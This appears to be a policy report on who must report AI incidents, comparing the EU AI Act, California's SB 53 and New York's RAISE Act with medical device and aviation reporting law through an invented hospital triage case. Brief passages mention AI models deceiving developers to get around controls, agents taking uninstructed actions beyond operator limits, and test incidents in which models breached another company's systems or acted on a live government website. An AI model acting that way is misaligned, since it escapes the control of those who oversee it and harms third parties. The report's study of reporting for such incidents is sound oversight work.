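# Who must report an incident: what AI policy takes from medical devices, aviation, cybersecurity and data protection

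## Who must report an AI incident today, and why writers look to older laws

Incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a public authority, that a product or system has caused or nearly caused harm. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have had to do this for decades. Reporting requirements for AI are recent and few. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

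Lawmakers who want to require incident reports must decide who has to make them, which is awkward because AI reaches people through a supply chain. Typically a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a second firm builds an application on it, and an organisation such as a hospital or a bank uses the application. The first two are developers ("providers" in EU law) and the third is the deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, takes three positions from the EU's AI Act: the deployer used the system "under its authority", the provider put it on the market under its own name, and the upstream provider supplied the component that failed. One firm can hold two positions. For example, under the study's coding rules, a provider that leaks what its users typed in is the deployer of the leaking process.

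*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, sets out four choices involved in any reporting rule: which events count, what a report contains, who must report and who merely may, and who receives the reports. The choices depend on one another. For example, if a law requires hospitals to report only events that injure more than fifty people, hospitals will have to report almost nothing. An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which a product or system caused harm, but each law sets its own threshold, and some also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

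Besides deciding whether developers or deployers should report, lawmakers can choose the kind of report. They can require a direct report to a public authority. They can require notice along the chain, in which one firm tells another what happened. Or they can encourage protected voluntary reports by promising confidentiality or limits on punishment.

### A hospital case

An invented case makes the laws easier to compare. A hospital uses an AI triage assistant in its emergency department. It bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model. One night the assistant underestimates how urgently a patient needs care, and the patient waits too long and suffers a serious injury. An outsider also gains access to patient records that had passed through the assistant.

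Each organisation knows part of what happened. Hospital staff know what rating they saw and how the patient fared. The software firm has the instructions it wrote for the model, the version history and perhaps the logs. The laboratory can test whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere, but it may not know that this hospital uses its model.

### What AI law requires in December 2026

Six measures in the EU and the US are relevant to AI incident reporting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) gives the reporting deadlines under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and under SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

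| Measure | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Tied to the postponed high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider first, then authorities | Immediately | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
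| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, to an appropriate authority | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | State oversight office | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
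| White House demand, October 2026 | AI companies | Federal government, those affected and the public | Immediately | No stated penalty |

In the EU the main duty to report falls on the software firm, as provider of the triage assistant. Article 73 covers a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The patient's injury qualifies, and the exposed records may too, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. A wrong rating that a nurse caught in time would not qualify, because the definition requires harm that has happened. The firm would have at most fifteen days to report, and the Act can count them from the day the deployer learned of the incident, even if the firm learned later.

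The hospital has its own duty under Article 26(5). It must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Telling the provider first lets the software firm correct a fault for all its customers at once, but it also gives the party with the most to lose the first look at the evidence. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes accountability for providers and, only "to a certain extent", for users. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 obliges anyone to tell the laboratory.

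None of this binds the hospital yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The date for AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, was delayed by twelve months, to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, Article 73 of the Act as passed in 2024 covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to device law.

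The status of Article 73 itself is less clear, but the software firm probably owes no report under it in December 2026. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to see which systems it could cover before the rules that make a system high-risk apply. The doubt arises because the article is in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, apart from the high-risk requirements, and the European Commission had announced August 2026 as its starting date.

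Article 55 does apply. It requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice spells out the details for the companies that signed it. Regulators have already received one such disclosure, over an OpenAI test that breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warn that the Act may not cover later incidents of this kind. In the hospital case, then, the laboratory is the only organisation that currently has a reporting duty under the AI Act, and it is the one farthest from the patient. It would first have to hear about the injury, and could then argue that the fault lay in the software firm's application and that its own model worked as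 intended.

American law starts from much larger events. SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass, which the statute ties to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
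- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no harm, so in one respect SB 53 covers more than Article 73. A single misjudged triage score fits none of the four kinds. New York's RAISE Act will not change this, because its final text adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill of June 2026, would impose a federal reporting duty on developers, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless enacted first.

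The broadest American demand for incident reports has the weakest legal basis. In October 2026 Anthropic told the government that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the demand applies to all AI companies and that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also did not define an incident. Read literally, it covers the hospital case, because the laboratory's model was involved, and it might also cover the software firm.

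Follow-up guidance from three federal agencies is more exact but much narrower. Its central term is "control incident", which Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The guidance also defines near misses and opens channels for reporting them. It is voluntary and does not cover a triage assistant that does its assigned job badly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that by November the task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, though this is a thin source, a news item on a software vendor's site.

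All of these American measures apply only to developers, and most cover only developers of the largest models. None of them requires the hospital to report. The EU will also require deployers to report, but not before December 2027.

### Developers alone, or deployers too

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to the RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for wider coverage, mainly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot observe what happens to it afterwards, so it cannot report an incident even if it is willing to. They conclude that reporting should "span the deployment supply chain". They also object to these laws selecting developers by the computing power used to train a model. In their view, autonomy, tool use and the setting in which a system operates are better guides to risk, and they cite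 a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models running locally powered a self-spreading computer worm. Their argument applies to the hospital case if the software firm runs downloaded weights on its own servers, where the laboratory that developed the model cannot observe what happens.

There is some evidence that a single source of reports misses incidents or details about them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This shows that monitoring software misses many incidents, but not that the people reporting them were deployers. Wei and Heim cite research on collisions between wildlife and aircraft in which staff of the US air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. This was a modest gain in a system that already captured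 an estimated 91% of collisions.

Writers who favour a developer-only rule usually mean that only developers should be required to report. Few argue that deployers should have no role. Bommasani and colleagues come close to the developer-only position, suggesting mandatory reporting for model developers and voluntary reporting for downstream users. Three considerations favour limiting the requirement to developers.

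The most obvious objection to a broader mandate is the burden. Sidhu and colleagues observe that it falls on both reporters and the authorities that must read the reports, especially where staff review each one by hand. Bommasani and colleagues note that small companies may lack the personnel to comply with rules, and point to US workplace-safety law, which partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. They are writing about small AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to a clinic with one administrator. It supports exempting small deployers more than it supports exempting a large hospital.

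Duplication is another problem. If the hospital, the software firm and the laboratory all report, the authority receives three accounts of one injury and must work out that they match. Bommasani and colleagues warn of reporting fatigue where processes multiply, and of criteria so inclusive that important reports get lost among trivial ones. *FLARE-AI* (2026) documents that today's voluntary schemes for reporting AI flaws do not work together, and presents a tool that sends one standardised report to several recipients. If a shared form can do that, duplication justifies building the form but is a rather weak reason to excuse deployers from reporting.

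Access to technical facts matters more. A hospital can say that the rating was wrong but usually cannot say why. Deployers may be unable to monitor even the text a model was given, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while providers run layers of automated checks on inputs and outputs and review their logs later. But developers may also lack information on downstream impact, particularly for open models, as Bommasani and colleagues concede. In the hospital case, only the hospital knows that anyone was hurt. Information therefore needs to move between firms, and a developer-only duty does not provide for that. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for clear handoffs and escalation paths between model developers, platform providers and deployers.

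### The argument from precedent

AI's own record is too short to settle who should report incidents, so writers look to industries with longer records. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, did this in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written when the US had no significant legislative initiative on the subject. It proposed combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It drew lessons from healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare; transport, where investigation boards traced root causes; and cybersecurity, where the US government was moving from voluntary standards to mandates. However, the proposal's summary identifies those who must report only as "relevant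 AI actors", and the definition it borrows from UNESCO ranges from researchers to end users, so it is unclear whether a hospital, for example, would have to report.

Wei and Heim are more systematic. They review reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sort each system along seven dimensions, which expand the California Report's four choices:

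- the policy goal, either learning about safety or holding someone accountable;
- who submits and who receives reports;
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security);
- how far the risk had developed, from a latent hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

The first dimension constrains the others. A system built for learning needs candid reports, and the threat of a fine discourages them, so few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish them. Wei and Heim reason that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along the supply chain, as it is with pesticides, so AI could copy industries that run separate reporting systems for different parties.

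They picked industries that already had robust reporting regimes and looked for best or common practices among them. This is a sensible way to collect design options, but it cannot show that reporting made those industries safer, because the comparison includes no industry without such a regime.

Other writers cite a single law or program: the US rules on medical device reports, NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American cyber-incident law CIRCIA, or the EU's data protection regulation GDPR. They tend to argue that an older law makes a certain party report, that the industry is better for it, and that AI law should therefore bind the equivalent party. This argument depends on three premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

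1. **The older law really places the duty where the writer says.** A statute may require the user of a product to tell only its manufacturer, or may leave staff free to report or not. Someone who cites either as "users must report to the government" has the law wrong.

2. **The duty produced reports or safety that would otherwise be missing.** A duty on paper is not a report. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. And where reports do arrive, some would have come anyway.

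3. **AI resembles that industry in the respect that made the duty work.** A duty on the people nearest to an accident works when they can tell that something went wrong. A burst pipe is obvious to whoever is standing beside it. A triage score that is too low looks like any other score, and the nurse who reads it may never connect it with what happened to the patient six hours later.

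## Medical devices: separate duties for manufacturers, importers and hospitals

American medical device law requires both a device's manufacturer and the institutions that use it to report what they learn when it harms someone. A hospital may have to notify the manufacturer, while the manufacturer has to notify the government. Neither can skip its own report just because it expects the other to file.

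The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules, which are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The deadlines in the Code's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) match those in the FDA's online summary, *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The importer deadlines were also the same in July 2026 in *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, from the Code's online edition (eCFR).

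| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User facility, such as a hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer; FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| User facility | Annual summary of its reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
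| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |

Apart from the annual summary, each deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event. Importers and manufacturers must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

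A hospital becomes aware of a reportable event when its medical staff obtain information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have been a factor in a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Staff do not need proof, and mistakes in using the device count. Hospitals also need not work out whether the device malfunctioned, as the law firm King & Spalding points out. If a doctor, nurse or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part, the hospital does not have to file a report but must keep the reasoning on file.

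Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so most near misses can go unreported. Doctors' offices have no duty to report as users, and distributors only have to keep records. Anyone, including patients and doctors, may report voluntarily through FDA's MedWatch program. Part 803 gives some protection to hospitals that do report. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the staff caused the harm, and FDA may disclose which hospital reported only in a few circumstances, such as an enforcement action or a message to the manufacturer.

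### The triage assistant under device law

Part 803 applies to the hospital case only if the triage assistant is a device. Under US law, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided they can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The triage assistant probably fails this condition, because it gives an urgency rating from a general-purpose model to an emergency nurse who has no time to check how the model reached it. It is therefore probably a device. The rules may change, as the FDA has requested feedback on regulating devices that use generative AI. Stanford scholars responded in October 2026, according to the web page that carries Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025).

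If the assistant is a device, the hospital has ten work days to tell the software firm about the patient's injury, and it need not tell FDA. The firm then has thirty calendar days to report to FDA. FDA could therefore learn of the injury about six weeks after hospital staff connected it with the assistant. If the patient had died, the hospital would also have had to tell FDA directly. If a nurse had caught the wrong rating in time, the hospital would not have had to report it. The firm would have had to report it only if it heard about the error and the error was a malfunction likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. Part 803 does not cover the exposed patient records.

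The laboratory probably has no duty to report. Part 803 treats a component maker as a manufacturer only if the component is itself a device that is ready to be used as is, and a general-purpose model is not sold as a device.

EU device law requires less of hospitals. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, while member states must encourage health professionals, users and patients to report suspected ones. Member states may require more. In the hospital case, the software firm would have to report the injury, but the hospital might have no duty to do so until Article 26(5) of the AI Act applies. *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Tan and colleagues, 2013) compared the US, the EU, Japan and China before that regulation and found that they divided responsibilities very differently, so device law does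 not provide a single precedent.

Encouraging health professionals to report incidents may not achieve much. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled 17 surveys of 5,373 health professionals and found that about 17% had ever reported a device-related event. In 16 surveys that asked about experience of such events, about 45% had encountered one. Results varied widely between surveys.

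### Why Congress added hospitals in 1990

Manufacturers and importers have had to report incidents since December 1984. Hospitals had no such duty until the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. By then, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had documented how little hospitals reported.

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems with ten types of device during 1984. The hospitals identified nearly 1,200 problems, of which 99% never reached FDA and about half never reached anyone outside the hospital. Even when a patient was hurt, hospitals told an outside organisation less than half the time.

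The 99% figure describes 1984, when the manufacturer rule had barely taken effect, so it does not show that reporting by manufacturers alone had failed. The survey does support the auditors' prediction that the new rule would bring only slight improvement, because manufacturers cannot report problems they never hear about. GAO (1989) provides evidence on the rule itself, finding that in any year since 1985 only about a quarter of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report had done so. GAO could not determine how many of the others had broken the rule.

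Requiring hospitals to report incidents could help manufacturers learn of more events and give FDA a second source to check manufacturers' reports against.

### Whether the hospital duty works

The early results were poor. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 additional reports a year, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that FDA received about 3,200 a year from hospitals and other user facilities between fiscal years 1992 and 1995. The Act did not require at least 57% of these reports, which described either malfunctions or injuries that the hospital needed to report only to the manufacturer. In a 1993 study of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% had heard of the requirements. FDA did not issue its final regulation until December 1995, and hospital staff worried about liability.

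Manufacturers still file the vast majority of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim (2015) that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in FDA's central database. A National Academies report attributes 93% to manufacturers, 1% to importers and about 3% to voluntary reporters, which leaves roughly 3% for user facilities.

Hospitals may supply much of the information that manufacturers file with FDA. Under Part 803, hospitals report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which must include the hospital's information in its own report to FDA. A hospital that followed the rule perfectly would send FDA individual reports only of deaths and of injuries from devices whose manufacturer it could not identify. Its share of direct reports would be small even if it were the original source of many others, so a small share would not by itself show that the hospital duty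 adds little.

Some evidence suggests that hospitals supply information for manufacturers' reports. According to GAO, FDA stated in 1993 that health facilities were the source of most reports reaching manufacturers. Reports from manufacturers also rose from about 19,000 a year in fiscal years 1987–90 to more than 70,600 a year in 1991–94, as the hospital duty took effect. However, it is unclear how much of the rise came from hospitals, because breast implants accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports in 1992–94 and FDA believed that manufacturers were also complying better with their own duty.

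Deaths are a better test, because hospitals must report them to both FDA and the manufacturer. From fiscal year 1992 to 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and user facilities reported 978. Part of the gap arose because manufacturers then had to forward every report from a health professional, even if they knew their device was not involved. I doubt this explains a sixfold difference, and FDA concluded in 1993 that user facilities were guilty of "gross underreporting or misunderstanding". Manufacturers were evidently hearing about many deaths that hospitals never reported to FDA.

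Later inspections suggest that some hospitals were not telling manufacturers either. FDA inspected 17 hospitals from December 2015, after contaminated duodenoscopes (tubes that doctors pass down the throat) had infected patients and surgical tools called morcellators had spread uterine cancer. It cited 15, according to King & Spalding. At Massachusetts General, inspectors found delays of 10 and 18 months in reporting two deaths (WCLK, 2016). *FDA Wants To Improve Hospital Medical Device Reporting* (Kern, 2016) quotes the agency as saying that the inspected hospitals were "not unique" and that there was "limited to no reporting" to FDA or manufacturers, though these hospitals were probably not typical, given what prompted the inspections. FDA imposed no penalties, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*.

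The hospital duty probably brings in some information that would otherwise be missing, but far less than Congress expected. The low share of direct reports is weak evidence either way. The inspections are better evidence that a duty achieves little when hospitals do not know about it and face no penalty for ignoring it.

Manufacturers are not reliable reporters either. Nearly 30% of the reports the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022 were late or lacked valid dates, according to a BMJ study described in Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025). Over 400,000 arrived at least six months after the manufacturer learned of the event (BMJ Group, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*).

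### Reports on AI-enabled devices

FDA's database already covers AI products that meet the definition of a device, so it offers some direct evidence of how Part 803 works for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, chiefly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. About 91% described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but neither report attributed the death to the device.

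The reports also lacked the details needed to find out how often manufacturers' reports begin in hospitals. None gave the location of the event, and 610 of the 943 did not indicate whether the original reporter was a health professional.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Only 52 had any report in FDA's database. Of the 43 that manufacturers or regulators had recalled, 29 had no report there. The researchers matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some. Even so, most of the faults behind the recalls seem to have been found without these reports.

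Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used a device were associated with roughly three times the hazard of recall, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71). This modestly supports asking deployers to report, since they are the ones who can see how staff use a system.

A 2026 review, *From model failure to system harm*, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. The review cautions that such reports do not give a reliable rate of harm. A small number of reports could mean that the devices are safe, or that nobody connected an injury with the software.

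Babic and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. An AI system may perform worse on patients who differ from those in its training data, or on one racial group, without any single output looking like a malfunction. Hospitals' duty to report serious injuries even when nothing malfunctioned helps, but somebody still has to suspect that the device contributed to the injury.

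### What AI writers take from the device rule

Writers on AI often refer to FDA reporting without distinguishing the mandatory rule for devices from voluntary reporting in healthcare. In November 2023, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the US president, recommended improving the monitoring of AI risks "through Adverse Event Reporting" (NAIAC, 2025). According to Wei and Heim, the committee modelled this recommendation on FDA's voluntary systems. It is therefore not a precedent for requiring hospitals, or anyone else, to report.

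*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), a later proposal by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, does cite the mandatory rule. It would require reports from "core AI developers" and leave reporting voluntary for downstream users and firms that build on models. It says this structure "mirrors successful reporting systems in other sectors" and gives the device rule as an example, noting that it binds manufacturers, importers and user facilities. But a rule that binds hospitals is a poor precedent for voluntary reporting by deployers. The proposal's better arguments, developers' technical knowledge and the risk of flooding the regulator with weak reports, do not depend on the device rule.

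A larger mismatch concerns which developer has to report. In the hospital case, Part 803 requires the software firm and the hospital to report, but not the laboratory that built the model. American AI laws do roughly the reverse. Part 803 is a precedent for making hospitals report AI incidents, although hospitals have often ignored it. A reporting duty for laboratories needs a different precedent, because device law treats a general-purpose model as, at most, a part of someone else's product.

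The laboratory may also be the last to hear about a problem. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a faulty product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency, with some telling more than one. Hospitals are not consumers, but if AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to the firm that sold the application. Part 803 requires the hospital to notify that firm, but it doesn't require anyone to pass the information on to the laboratory.

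Intended use is another difficulty. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, which include the claims on the label, or to perform as intended. A triage product can have a stated error rate to compare a wrong rating with, but a laboratory that sells a model for almost any purpose has usually made no claim about triage. If the hospital had skipped the software firm and written its own triage instructions for a general-purpose chatbot, it would be unclear who the manufacturer was, because the laboratory never offered a triage tool and the hospital arguably made one itself.

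If a hospital cannot identify a device's manufacturer, Part 803 requires it to report serious injuries to FDA instead. An AI law could similarly require deployers to report directly to an authority when they cannot tell which developer is responsible.

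## Aviation: mandatory reports from operators and designers, protected voluntary reports from staff

Device law places its reporting duties on organisations. Aviation law also places some on individual workers, and offers them protection in return. Writers on AI often cite aviation as a single model, but it has three separate arrangements for learning from failures:

- mandatory occurrence reports, which airlines, designers and (in the EU) staff in certain roles must make;
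- protected voluntary reports, in which staff describe mistakes and near misses, often their own;
- independent accident investigation, by a body that looks for causes and cannot punish anyone.

These arrangements support one another. Investigators hear of a crash because the operator must report it, and pilots volunteer reports partly to avoid penalties the regulator could otherwise impose for what they did.

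### EU law: a personal duty to report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers events that endanger an aircraft or a person, and events that could do so if nobody corrected them. It therefore includes near misses. Where an event may pose a significant risk and is of a listed type, people in these roles must report it:

- the pilot in command, or the next crew member in the chain of command if the pilot cannot report;
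- people who design, manufacture, maintain or modify aircraft or their parts under official oversight;
- people who certify an aircraft as airworthy or release it to service;
- air traffic controllers, and technicians who look after navigation equipment;
- airport safety staff and ground handlers.

Each person has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority, or the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) if EASA certified the organisation. An authority should therefore hear of the event within about six days. If the employer analyses the event and finds a safety risk, it must send any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the original report. Final results, where required, are in principle due within three months.

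Few people will report their own mistakes if doing so could end their careers. The regulation therefore adopts a principle called "just culture": front-line staff should not be punished for acts in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. Authorities may not use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the people it mentions. Subject to national criminal law, states also may not prosecute inadvertent breaches that they know about only from a report.

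These protections do not stop injured people from suing. Staff lose them for wilful misconduct, or for "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Under the preamble, someone who intentionally fails to report an event they had a duty to report should also lose protection.

This confidentiality means that organisations have to report some events twice, because authorities may use the reports only to improve safety and so cannot pass them to security agencies. The Commission gave laser interference with aircraft as an example when it amended the list of reportable events in July 2026, according to the recitals in Europalov's *Etterforsking og forebygging av flyulykker* (2026), a Norwegian page on the amendment. The amendment also added information security incidents that make a system behave abnormally, though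 Papageorgiou (2026) stresses in *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security* that this does not cover every cyber event. AI incidents often raise both safety and security questions, as the hospital case does, so a strict confidentiality rule for AI would probably cause similar double reporting.

### US law: separate duties for operators and designers

American law gives the mandatory duties to organisations and divides them by what each is likely to know.

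| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Accident or listed serious incident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Immediately; written report within 10 days of an accident |
| Airline | Listed defects found in service | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 96 hours after the end of the reporting day |
| Repair station | Serious defect | FAA | 96 hours after discovery |
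| Holder of a design approval | Failure that led to a listed occurrence | FAA | 24 hours after determining that it happened |

The first duty is to notify the NTSB of accidents and certain listed incidents. It falls on operators under Part 830 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988). An operator is anyone who "causes or authorizes" a flight, such as the aircraft's owner or lessee. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage. The listed incidents include in-flight fires and some near misses, such as an airliner landing on the wrong runway. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and internal documents for the NTSB. The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the FAA and can recommend changes but not impose them.

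Airlines must report defects under section 121.703 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a parallel rule in the Code, *Service difficulty reports*, applies to commuter and on-demand carriers. Defects found in service can be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

Section 21.3, quoted in training material from the repair-station association ARSA (2023), sets out the designer's duty. Companies that hold a design approval for an aircraft, an engine or certain parts must report failures that they determine have caused any of a list of dangerous occurrences, and defects that could cause one.

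Two exemptions in the text that ARSA reproduces matter for AI. A designer need not report a failure that someone else has already reported to the FAA, which addresses the worry about duplicate reports. It also need not report a failure that it determines was caused by "improper maintenance or use". US medical device law, by contrast, counts user error as a cause of reportable incidents. If AI law copied the second aviation exemption, a laboratory could avoid reporting many incidents by blaming how customers used its model.

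The deadline also depends on the designer's judgement, since the 24 hours start only when the designer has determined that a reportable failure occurred. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer's judgement can delay disclosure. Boeing engineers found in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work as specified on many of the aircraft. The company concluded that safety was unaffected, and told the FAA only after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018.

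Section 21.3 does not cover foreign manufacturers of aircraft approved in the US. The FAA reasoned when it wrote the rule that it could get the information from authorities in the country of manufacture. American regulators have no such arrangement for AI models developed in China, so an AI law would need another source, and deployers are the obvious candidates.

### Voluntary reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA then started a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as the recipient, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety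 Reporting System (ASRS). It works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an event, without needing the employer's permission.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. They may phone the reporter for details. Reports of accidents and crimes go to the authorities with names attached.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, which serves as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details.
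4. NASA makes anonymised reports available in a public database and publishes lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.
5. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the reporter can use the proof of filing to avoid a penalty.

The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no FAA violation in the previous five years and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

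In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes an incident he reported. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he was cleared to enter controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing bad happened, and few mandatory schemes would have covered it.

ASRS has received over 2 million reports, which is good evidence that aviation workers trust it. The total doesn't measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Because people choose what to report, the reports also can't be used to estimate how common a problem is.

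Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found in its preliminary investigation that voluntary reports and FAA data had shown the danger for years. Helicopters had triggered collision-avoidance alerts in airliners there at least once a month from 2011 to 2024.

Wei and Heim cite a high reporting rate for wildlife collisions, which is firmer evidence that voluntary reporting can be thorough because there is no general duty to report these collisions. But bird strikes are easy to notice, since they often leave a carcass or a dent.

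The railway version of ASRS is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA also receives these reports, but workers can take part only if their railroad has joined under an agreement with its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined. Many railroads are tiny, so this count may understate the share of workers covered, but it suggests that a voluntary scheme grows slowly when employers decide whether their staff can use it.

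Airlines must run internal schemes through which staff can choose to report. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), an organisation with a safety management system must include voluntary, non-punitive reporting in it. EU law similarly requires organisations to run a voluntary system alongside the mandatory one. The FAA itself has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, as Wei and Heim note.

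### The triage assistant under aviation rules

In the hospital case, the hospital would be the operator, because it decides to use the triage assistant. The software firm would be the designer of the finished product, and the laboratory would resemble an engine maker, whose product goes into someone else's aircraft. The nurse who reads the ratings would be closest to the pilot. Engineers at the software firm and the laboratory would correspond to design staff.

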